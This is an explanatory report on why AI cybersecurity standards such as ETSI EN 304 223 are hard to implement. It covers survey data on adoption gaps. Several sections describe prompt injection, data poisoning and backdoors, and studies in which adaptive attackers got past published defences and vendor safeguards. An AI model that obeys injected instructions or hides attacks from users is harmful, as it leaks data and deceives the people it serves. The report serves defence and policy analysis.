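# Why AI Cybersecurity Policies Are Hard to Put into Practice

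## What do AI cybersecurity policies ask for, and of whom?

AI security is the part of cybersecurity that protects AI models, their data and the systems that organisations build on them. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have published AI security policies that cover the whole lifecycle of an AI system: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. These policies consist largely of security controls, which are technical or procedural measures that lower a risk, such as access limits, testing or logging. The adoption gap is the difference between the controls that policies recommend and those that organisations have in place.

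The main series of AI cybersecurity policies led to the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It contains 72 provisions under 13 principles.

### Securing AI and using AI for security

These policies leave aside the use of AI as a tool by attackers and defenders, though the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has written about both. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that AI can uncover and exploit old weaknesses in British organisations that bought their technology cheaply. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* explains that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. In both cases the target may be an ordinary payroll server, whereas in AI security the target is the AI system itself. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security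 of AI*, a 2024 consultation on a draft code, likewise covered risks to AI but not the cybersecurity risks that stem from it.

Misuse is a borderline case for AI cybersecurity, because someone who gets a working chatbot to write disinformation has not broken into anything. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a companion to the standard, treats misuse as out of scope but lists seven controls that reduce it, including access control, rate limits and logging.

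### What is new about attacking an AI system

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a machine-learning model as one that recognises patterns in data without a person having programmed the rules. Anyone who can influence the model's training data, or its inputs when it is in use, therefore has a way to influence what it does.

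A firm of 60 people, for example, might buy access to a provider's large language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. It might then use the model to build a customer-service assistant that reads incoming emails and the firm's customer records.

The most direct threat to this assistant is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The model receives the firm's instructions and the customer's email together as text, so an attacker can send an email with an instruction to put another customer's address in the reply. Specialists call the attack indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in material the system reads, such as an email or a PDF.

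Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data to change how the model behaves. The firm did not train its model, so it depends on the provider to guard against this, unless it later adapts the model using its own past emails. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all, and requires them to document where their public training data came from so that they can trace a reported attack.

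In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input that it will get wrong. For example, a fraudster might arrange a series of payments so that a bank's fraud-detection model classifies them as normal. Model theft can mean copying the model's files, but an attacker can also send the model many queries and use the answers to build an approximate copy, which ETSI calls model extraction. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to infer sensitive facts about its training data.

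The rest is ordinary cybersecurity. A stolen password to the customer database or an unpatched software library endangers the assistant as it would a web shop. The UK government commissioned *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* to separate weaknesses specific to AI from those of traditional software. Some threats fall into both categories. A model file from an outside source can run hostile code on the computer that loads it, as other untrusted software can, and NCSC and CISA advise organisations to scan and isolate such files in the same way. Excessive permissions are also an old problem, but they matter more when a stranger's email can steer the program that has them.

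### From guidelines to a European standard

The NCSC and CISA published their guidelines in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover four areas, from secure design to secure operation and maintenance, and mainly address the "providers" of AI systems. Users often cannot inspect the components they buy or lack the expertise to judge them. The NCSC and CISA therefore want the providers of those components to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the AI supply chain (the outside models, datasets, software libraries and services on which an AI system depends). This reasoning has shaped later policies.

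The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then turned guidance into a draft code with 12 principles and consulted on it from May to August 2024. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 responses. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%, but only 45% of those who answered the question thought the code had enough detail, and 32% thought it did not. After the consultation, DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on end of life, and replaced the term "data controller", which has its own meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian". It also commissioned a separate guide to address the complaint about detail. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* works through the provisions for four cases: a chatbot built on a bought model, a fraud-detection system, a company selling its own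 language model and a small organisation developing an open one.

DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, and the government took it to ETSI, which issued a technical specification based on it that April. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 trackable items in the specification. A full European standard needs wider agreement, and the national standards bodies of over 30 European countries took part in the consultation, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. The standard differs little from the UK code. Both have the same 13 principles and the same number of provisions, and one of the few visible differences is that the standard's definition of a system operator also includes organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance.

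*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the NCSC called for isolation, human oversight and tight access controls for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools with little step-by-step direction.

### Roles, phases and principles

The standard assigns its provisions to roles, and one organisation can hold several of them. A developer builds or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator runs an AI system in its own business, whether it built the system or bought it. A data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. They mostly receive information and protection, and only one provision, on protecting sensitive data from unauthorised access, gives them a duty by name. After its consultation, DSIT added "affected entities",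 which are people and technologies that do not use the system but may be affected by it.

The table lists the five phases. It counts provisions with at least one "shall" separately from those with only "should". Each example is a "shall" statement.

| Phase | Principles | "Shall" / "should" only | Example | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 Awareness of threats; 2 Design for security; 3 Threat and risk management; 4 Human responsibility | 18 / 8 | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risk | Developers and system operators |
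| Development | 5 Assets; 6 Infrastructure; 7 Supply chain; 8 Documentation; 9 Testing | 22 / 9 | Keep a full inventory of assets and the connections between them | Developers, system operators and data custodians |
| Deployment | 10 Communication with end-users and affected entities | 4 / 1 | Tell end-users where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored | System operators, with information from any outside developer |
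| Maintenance | 11 Updates; 12 Monitoring | 3 / 5 | Log system and user actions | System operators |
| End of life | 13 Disposal of data and models | 2 / 0 | Securely delete data and configuration details when retiring a system | Developers or system operators, involving data custodians |

Of the 72 provisions, 57 belong to design and development. Some of these, such as the duty to maintain an incident plan, still apply after launch, but the emphasis is on what happens before. Maintenance is also the only phase with more recommendations than requirements.

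### "Shall", "should" and the law

ETSI's drafting rules do not allow "must", so the standard uses "shall" for requirements, and it uses "should" for recommendations. It has 49 requirements and 23 recommendations, though a few provisions contain both. For example, an organisation that works with an outside provider shall carry out due diligence on it and should ensure that the provider follows the standard. DSIT expects anyone who claims to follow the code to meet at least every "shall".

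The choice of verb can decide how much protection a provision gives. System operators "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them for signs of a breach. Developers and operators only "should" use independent security testers. DSIT changed the verb in some provisions after its consultation, raising guidance for end-users to a "shall" and lowering the ability to restore a system to a known good state to a "should". The government response says that continuous monitoring of infrastructure also became a "shall", but DSIT's published code and the standard both use "should". Even a "shall" can leave room for judgement, since ETSI lets operators consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance of risk when they decide how to treat the threats they have found.

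None of these verbs creates a legal duty by itself. The UK code is voluntary official guidance, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A minority of respondents wanted the government to make its requirements mandatory at once, but DSIT chose to pursue an international standard instead. The move to a European standard obliged standards bodies to adopt the text nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard by 30 September 2026. Companies may still ignore it unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them to follow it.

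ETSI presents EN 304 223 as support for the cybersecurity provisions of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. This does not by itself make it a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard whose users are presumed to comply with an EU law. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223 in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A separate European draft, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), covers similar topics.

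### What the standard would require of the 60-person firm

The firm built the assistant using a language model it did not make, so it fits two of DSIT's categories. DSIT classes an organisation that only uses third-party AI components as a system operator, and one that creates an AI system for in-house use as a developer. The firm is also a data custodian because it controls access to the customer records. Its obligations would change little if it counted only as an operator, because 37 of the 49 "shall" provisions fall on operators, either by name or because they apply to organisations generally. Some of the 37 apply only in certain cases, such as when a model is poorly documented.

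At the design stage, the firm must write down what the assistant is for, what security risks it brings and how the firm will reduce them. ETSI's guide suggests asking whether a simpler tool would do, since a language model is a risky choice for a job such as sorting messages by tone. Staff must receive AI security training suited to their roles. For developers in a small organisation, the guide accepts coding standards, code reviews and mentoring as training. The firm must also examine the model provider's security and draw up a threat model, a structured account of who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. If the bought model accepts images, the threat model needs to include attacks through images even if the assistant handles only text. Permissions need particular care, because an assistant that can open only the record of the customer who wrote in can leak much less than one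 that can search the whole database. The guide advises listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm each could do. The firm should also design in human oversight, for instance by having an employee approve sensitive replies.

Most of the paperwork comes during development. The firm must keep an inventory of its models, data, prompts and software, and record changes to them. It must protect the customer records and check the material that goes into the assistant. It must also publish a policy telling outsiders how to report a security flaw, and write, test and maintain separate plans for handling incidents and for recovery. Although the provider will have tested the model, the firm must re-run evaluations on it and then test the finished assistant before launch. It should hire independent testers with skills relevant to AI.

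When the assistant goes live, the firm must tell end-users how it will use and store their data, including whether anyone will retrain a model on it. It must also give them guidance on the assistant's limits and likely failures. The model provider holds much of this information, and the standard requires an outside developer to share it. If an attack succeeds, the firm should help the people affected contain the damage, following a process agreed in its contracts.

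During maintenance, the firm must log what the assistant and its users do, deliver security updates, and tell end-users before it changes the model. It should check the logs for odd behaviour. After a major update, it should test the model's security again as if the model were new.

If the firm retires the assistant, it must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details, and it must involve whoever is responsible for the customer records. The firm must also involve them if it hands a model or training data to another company.

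## How far does practice fall short of the policies?

Large surveys ask broad questions, such as whether an organisation has any practice for managing the security risks of AI, rather than checking it against each of the European standard's 72 provisions. A business that has taken a single step can answer yes, but most UK businesses that use AI do not meet even this lenient test.

### UK businesses

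The strongest evidence comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly government survey of a random sample of UK businesses, including very small ones. The research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and weighted their answers to match the business population by size, sector and region. The survey excludes sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence.

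This was the first survey in the series with a section on AI. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Ipsos asked only this 31% about AI security. Of these businesses, 24% had practices or processes to manage the security risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months and 31% had no plans to.

Since 24% of 31% is 7.4%, about 7% of all UK businesses have such practices. That figure overstates the gap, because most businesses do not use AI, and 45% told Ipsos that it was not relevant to them. The rate among the 21% that have adopted AI would be a better measure, but the 24% is for a group that also includes businesses still adopting AI or only considering it. The rate among adopters could be at most about 35% (7.4 divided by 21), if every business with security practices had already adopted AI. If adopters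 were no different from the rest of the group, it would be 24%.

Sampling error makes little difference to this finding. DSIT's technical report gives an effective sample of 1,376 businesses after weighting, which implies a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either side of the 24%. At the top of that range, at most about 41% of businesses using AI would report a security practice for it. DSIT also equates 43% of businesses with about 612,000, so the survey represents about 1.4 million. About 300,000 of them use AI, and on the central estimate at least 190,000 of those report no security practice for it.

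These figures mostly describe very small firms. Micro businesses, with one to nine employees, make up 81% of UK businesses, excluding sole traders. Larger businesses are more likely to adopt AI (39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones do) and tend to have more security controls in general.

### What businesses count as a security practice

DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) provides a baseline. IFF Research conducted the survey by telephone in January and February 2024, interviewing 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 that already used it, 40% said they had security practices specifically for their AI technology, 47% said they had none and 13% were unsure.

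That 40% is higher than the 35% ceiling for late 2025, but the two samples are too different to show a decline. Medium and large businesses made up 30% of the 2024 sample, about ten times their share of the business population. DSIT wanted enough of them to analyse, and it did not weight the results because the weights would have been too large for so small a sample. The participants also took more care over ordinary security than most businesses. A third had carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses) in the previous year, compared with 11% of businesses in the 2023 Breaches Survey. Among the micro businesses in the 2024 sample, 31% had practices for AI, much closer to the later result. The surveys show no clear progress between early 2024 and late 2025, a period in which DSIT published its code, but the differences between the samples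 could hide a modest improvement.

Only 31% of businesses that had bought ready-made AI products had specific practices, compared with 63% of those that had outsourced the development, although the second figure is based on just 35 businesses. Buying a ready-made system was the most common way of obtaining each type of AI in the survey.

IFF also asked the 150 businesses that had practices, or intended to have them, what these were. The most common answer, from 27%, was firewalls for AI, which could mean an ordinary network firewall or a filter on what goes into a model. Another 19% mentioned keeping personal data from third parties, 7% mentioned usage policies and 2% mentioned staff training, while 29% could not say what the practices were. None of the published categories covers threat modelling or testing a model against attack, both of which the standard requires. A business that relies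 on a password and a usage policy would count as having AI security practices in this survey, but would not yet meet most of the standard's requirements.

Some businesses without specific practices said they had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it (14%), or that they did not use AI for anything sensitive (14%). Others said they did not use AI widely enough to need special measures (11%) or that their general security practices already covered AI (10%).

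When IFF asked all 350 businesses what security features they expected AI companies to build into their products, 39% said none and 33% were unsure. Under the policies, providers should take responsibility for customers further down the supply chain, but these answers suggest that many customers are not pressing them to.

### Ordinary controls that AI systems also need

Much of the standard applies familiar security measures to AI, and many businesses lack those measures for their other systems. The table gives results from Breaches Survey questions that correspond roughly to several of the standard's requirements. The results are for all businesses, whether or not they use AI. The 60-person firm with the customer-service assistant would count as a medium business (50 to 249 employees).

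| Requirement in the standard | Nearest measure in the Breaches Survey | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and manage risks | Cyber risk assessment in the past year | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Keep an inventory of assets | List of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Train staff | Cyber security training or awareness sessions in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Examine suppliers' security | Formal review of risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |
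| Maintain an incident plan | Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Log system and user actions | Security monitoring tools or any monitoring of users | 48% | 80% | 91% |

The match is loose, and in most rows the standard requires more. For instance, a list of critical assets covers much less than an inventory of models, prompts and datasets with the connections between them. But about four in ten medium businesses don't have even a list of critical assets, so they would have to start an AI inventory from nothing. Seven in ten do not formally review their suppliers, which matters a great deal for a firm whose AI assistant runs on another company's model.

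Part of the adoption gap predates the AI policies. DSIT found that only 3% of businesses, and 30% of large businesses, had acted in all ten areas of the government's general guidance, *10 Steps to Cyber Security*.

### Organisations that have had a breach

IBM's yearly study of organisations that have suffered a data breach covers individual AI controls in more detail than the UK surveys do. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the study, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), the latest edition includes 602 organisations worldwide that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026.

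ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that only 32% of the organisations had a finished AI governance policy, down from 37% a year earlier. Of the other 68%, those with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35% of the total, while those still developing one rose from 22% to 33%. The share that had at least begun a policy therefore rose from 59% to 65%.

Sources disagree about which organisations the 68% describes. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, applies it only to organisations that had an AI-related incident, while ComplexDiscovery applies it to all the breached organisations. The equivalent figure in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covered all organisations in the study, which supports ComplexDiscovery's reading.

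The denominator matters even more for the individual controls. The reported percentages fell for five of the six controls that Ponemon measured in both years, but IBM's 2025 percentages cover only the 37% of organisations that had a policy. The last two columns of the table convert the percentages into shares of all organisations in the study, assuming that the 2026 figures also cover only organisations with a policy.

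| Control | 2025 | 2026 | Share of all, 2025 | Share of all, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% | 17% | 12% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% | 14% | 11% |
| AI governance frameworks | 39% | 33% | 14% | 11% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% | 8% | 8% |

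On this assumption, adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, did not spread, because the larger percentage using it came from a smaller group. ComplexDiscovery instead treats the 2026 percentages as shares of all 602 organisations. If that is right, the two years have different denominators and the fall may not be real. Strict approval, for example, would have risen from 17% of all organisations (counting only those with a policy) to 38%. The claim that five of six controls declined holds only if both years have the same denominator.

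Even then, the declines are weak evidence of a trend. Ponemon recruits a different set of organisations each year, so the figures do not show that any organisation dropped a control. IBM warns that the sample is not statistical and that margins of error do not apply to it. Even if both samples had been random, chance could explain the fall from 37% to 32%, because samples of this size can differ by a little over five points by chance. Chance could also explain the drop in strict approval from 45% to 38% if only organisations with a policy answered, since there would then be fewer respondents. The 11-point rise in unfinished policies is well outside the range of chance and is the best-supported change in the data.

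The study may also overstate or understate adoption. IBM believes that its sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy and security programmes, which would make adoption look higher than it is. But all of them had suffered a breach, and organisations with weak controls may be more likely to suffer one. IBM also sells the kind of security products that its findings favour. Some of its numbers are hard to reconcile. In the 2025 report, IBM says that 63% of organisations have no AI governance policies, and a few pages later that 87% have no policies or processes to reduce AI risk.

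Access control is the clearest case of a basic requirement that organisations have not met. The standard requires organisations to limit access, but IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. The article also reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. That figure covers only the fifth or so of the sample whose AI models or applications attackers had breached, and these organisations were judging their own controls with hindsight, so it is not an adoption rate.

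Controls on AI agents are similarly incomplete. Baker Donelson reports that 46% of organisations secured the non-human identities (credentials issued to programs or agents instead of people) in their AI workflows. Of those, 36% monitored how the identities behaved, or about 17% of the whole sample.

### Why the World Economic Forum's figure is higher

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, a worldwide survey of business and security leaders, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% the year before. This is much more encouraging than the 24% in the Breaches Survey and the 40% with access controls in IBM's study, but all three figures can be true.

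One reason is that the organisations differ in size. A survey of business and security leaders will reach few firms with five employees, but such firms dominate the UK figures. On a comparable question about software in general, DSIT found in the Breaches Survey that 22% of all businesses considered cyber security to a large extent when buying it, compared with 54% of medium businesses and 69% of large ones. The Forum's 64% for AI tools is close to the figure for large UK businesses buying any kind of software.

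The Forum also measures a different activity, assessing tools, and an organisation can assess a tool, find a weakness and buy it anyway. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business told Ipsos about a customer-management system that did not support multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. The business adopted the system even though the interviewee had raised the problem during the purchase. If the product had been an AI tool, the business could have counted towards the Forum's 64% without having multi-factor authentication.

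Assessment is also among the easier steps to add, since it can consist of a questionnaire that the buyer sends to the vendor. Access controls need someone to decide who may use each model and dataset, and to keep those permissions up to date, so assessments may well spread first. The growth in unfinished policies among the breached organisations IBM studied fits the same pattern, in which organisations have started work on AI security but have not yet put much of it into effect.

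### What self-reported surveys miss

All these figures are self-reported, and nobody inspected the organisations' systems. DSIT notes that respondents may give answers that reflect well on them. Such answers would make adoption look higher than it is, although Ipsos tries to limit them by promising confidentiality.

Respondents may also not know which protections their organisation has in place. Ipsos asks for the person most responsible for cyber security, but in micro businesses this is usually the owner or another senior manager, and only 3% of micro-business respondents had an IT role. In the Breaches Survey, 77% of businesses said they protected personal data with techniques such as encryption or anonymisation. Yet in follow-up interviews, DSIT found a few organisations that assumed their data was encrypted without being certain, particularly when a supplier held it. Among the breached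 organisations in IBM's 2026 study, 53% had not encrypted their sensitive data at the time, according to ComplexDiscovery. The two groups differ, but an organisation that has just investigated a breach also has more reason to know what it had encrypted.

Other errors make adoption look lower. A business that restricts access to all its systems, including its AI tools, might truthfully say it has no practice specific to AI. In the 2024 survey, 10% of the businesses that had no AI-specific practices, or did not intend to have any, said their general security practices covered AI. These businesses may have had some of the right protections, though ordinary access limits and backups would do little against prompt injection.

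Surveys also undercount AI use because managers cannot report shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Employees at some of the 45% of businesses that called AI irrelevant to them probably paste work into a chatbot. Ipsos did not ask those businesses about AI security, so its results omit any gaps in their practice.

The surveys were carried out too early to show whether the European standard has changed what organisations do. Ipsos finished its fieldwork in December 2025, the month in which ETSI adopted the standard, and the last breaches in IBM's study date from February 2026. The figures can reflect the effect of the UK code, but it was then less than a year old.

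## Are there workable security products and methods for each requirement?

An organisation may lack a security control because it ignored one that works, because it found only experimental versions, or because nobody has yet made a reliable one. The adoption surveys do not separate these cases. The difference matters because a business with more money could buy access limits for its AI system, but not a filter that stops every prompt injection.

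A mature control is one that organisations already use on ordinary IT systems, with established tools and well-understood results. An immature control works to some extent, but suppliers still build it case by case and have no agreed method. A control is unreliable if it often fails against an attacker who knows how it works and keeps trying.

ETSI does not grade its requirements in this way, so the placings in the table are a judgement.

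| Requirement in the standard | State of the control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access and permissions | Mature | Ordinary software enforces the limits, whatever the model produces |
| Keep inventories and logs, and plan for incidents | Mature | Existing tools and templates carry over, with models, prompts and datasets added |
| Let others verify model files | Mature | A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, reveals later changes, though not flaws present from the start |
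| Dispose of data and models | Mature for stored files, immature for models | Secure deletion is routine, but removing one dataset's influence from a trained model is not |
| Model threats and test security | Immature for AI | Penetration testing is well established, but testers are still working out how to apply it to models |
| Monitor the system's behaviour | Immature | Logging is routine, but providers have no common way to recognise a manipulated model |
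| Withstand hostile inputs, including prompt injection | No reliable control | Language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data |
| Check training data for poisoning | No reliable control | Poisoned records can look normal, and stronger attacks have broken automatic defences |

Most of the standard is feasible. More than half of its 49 "shall" provisions call for training, a record, a plan, an assessment or a notice, all of which an organisation can produce with existing methods. The clearest exception requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which nobody can guarantee for a language model today. ETSI warns in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls, and it requires developers to tell system operators about threats that the developers cannot resolve.

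### What AI security providers offer

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports a survey of 50 AI security providers, which Pye Tait Consulting ran between November 2025 and January 2026. Other research for DSIT had identified 111 such providers in the UK market. The consultants asked how far each provider's services helped customers meet requirements based on the standard's principles.

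Coverage was best in design and development. Among providers, 78% had a service with evaluating threats and managing risks as a primary aim, 77% had such a service for testing and evaluation, and 72% had one for securing infrastructure. But 27% offered nothing for the disposal of data and models, 16% offered nothing for security updates, and 16% offered nothing for communication with end-users.

Providers named penetration testing more often than any other service. Some had adapted it to AI, for example by testing how a model responds to hostile inputs, and some had developed their own evaluation methods. Services were more fragmented in the later phases of deployment, maintenance and end of life, where only a handful of providers named any one service and many described bespoke or experimental monitoring. Smaller providers typically offered only one or two AI services, so the 60-person firm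 with the customer-service assistant might need several suppliers.

The sellers rated their own coverage in a survey for a government department that promotes the standard. They responded to one-line summaries of the principles without seeing the detailed provisions, so a company that sells penetration tests could truthfully call testing a primary aim even if it had never tested a language model for prompt injection. The survey covered what the services are for but didn't measure how well they work. A tester might show the firm that its assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email but have no complete fix to sell.

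The gap in disposal services may have more to do with the market than the technology. Providers that offered little or nothing for a principle mostly said it was not a priority, they did not work in that area, or demand was low.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

SQL injection, an older attack on databases, has a complete fix. On a vulnerable website, text that a visitor types into a form can run as a command to the database. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so the database can only treat that text as data.

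David C, an NCSC technical director, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark the email as data or scan it for suspicious content. These methods make the model more likely to separate instructions from data, but they do not guarantee it.

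David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises organisations to limit the damage it can do. One rule in the post is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The firm's assistant should therefore have access only to the sender's own record, and only after the firm has verified who the sender is. David C also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may need to use something other than a language model.

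### Why poisoned data is hard to find

A poisoned record can look like any other, and its effect may appear only after training, when the model's input contains a particular word or image. Specialists call this hidden response a backdoor. Large language models also train on far more text than people could check, much of it from public websites. Even the firm's own past emails would carry some of this risk if used for training, because outsiders wrote many of them.

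ETSI requires records of where public training data came from. These records help a developer trace a reported attack, but they do not reveal an attack that nobody has noticed.

Automatic defences against data poisoning have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that broke defences against poisoning and backdoors, as well as failures of unlearning methods, which try to remove particular information from a trained model. A developer that finds poisoned data may therefore have to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. Recent tests provide much less evidence about poisoning defences than about prompt injection defences, so the judgement that poisoning defences are unreliable is based more on this record and on the difficulty of the problem.

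### Tests against attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested prompt-injection defences on a fixed list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies how a defence responds and changes the attack to get past it.

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). In the original tests of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences relied on how the developer arranged the prompt. One marked the trusted text, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted material. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing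 power, so their results show that the defences can fail but not how much a criminal would have to spend.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar 2025 result, in which Zhan and colleagues tested eight indirect-injection defences and got past each one more than half the time.

AI companies now train their models against adaptive attackers, with considerable success. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned by competing against models trained to resist it. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which reach the model through the chat itself.

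Indirect injections, which could reach the firm's assistant in an email, remain harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that they succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a robustness score for the newer GPT-6 Sol that implies a failure rate of 2.87%, or about one attack in 35. OpenAI's test attacks may well be stronger than most malicious emails, but they cannot include techniques the company has not discovered.

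A failure rate of a few per cent is a serious weakness if attackers can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets were evidently much harder to break than others.

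Gray Swan also ran a public contest with AI companies and government institutes, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and found successful attacks on all of them. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants usually had to both make the model carry out a harmful action and hide the attack from the user.

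Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see more of the conversation than a real attacker usually would. But human contestants were not the strongest possible attackers. When OpenAI recreated the contest's scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers.

Newer models and added safeguards have reduced attack success rates to zero in some tests. The Decoder reports that attacks through a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5 alone, and never when Anthropic added Auto Mode, which scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a similar result for Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An outside company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack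 succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that target, and it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time. Rehberger's sample was small, but it showed that a system can block every attack in a fixed set of scenarios and still not be secure.

### Controls outside the model

The controls that have held up best do not rely on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only set-up that held up used a filter in ordinary application code to check each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test suited this kind of filter, because a program can search a reply for a known secret.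 It would have more trouble spotting a misleading summary of a customer's complaint.

For AI agents, the equivalent is a program that checks each action against fixed rules before it takes effect. One such system, Progent, restricts which tools an agent can use and how. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they adapted to Progent did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%.

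This was a small test, with one fairly weak model and one type of adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have tested most such systems mainly on fixed lists of attacks, the same practice that made earlier defences look strong. Ordinary permission limits are mature, but software that decides which actions an agent may take for each task is not yet. This software must also separate trusted text from untrusted text. Most designs treat everything the user enters as trusted, so they can fail if an employee pastes in a hostile email.

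### What controls cost in speed and usefulness

Controls outside the model can make an agent slower and less capable. CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from and restricts what an agent may do with it, completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within the threat model its designers set. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which raises the cost of each task and usually the waiting time. The reported loss of usefulness was smaller for another system, RTBAS, at about 2%.

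Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse in less obvious ways. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to follow trusted instructions over conflicting ones from less trusted sources. The model's scores on science and mathematics exams barely changed, and OpenAI published the results under the heading "No capability regressions". But its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and its preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that training against GPT-Red did not affect the model's normal capabilities.

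Strict limits on permissions can reduce an agent's usefulness far more. The Record, reporting on the NCSC post, notes that one proposed solution would, by its author's admission, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The loss depends on the agent's job. The firm's assistant would lose little if it could see only the sender's record when answering a question about a bill. An agent that had to read suppliers' emails and then reschedule deliveries for many customers could not do its job under the same rule, unless an employee approved the changes.

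## Why is it hard to turn a written requirement into a design?

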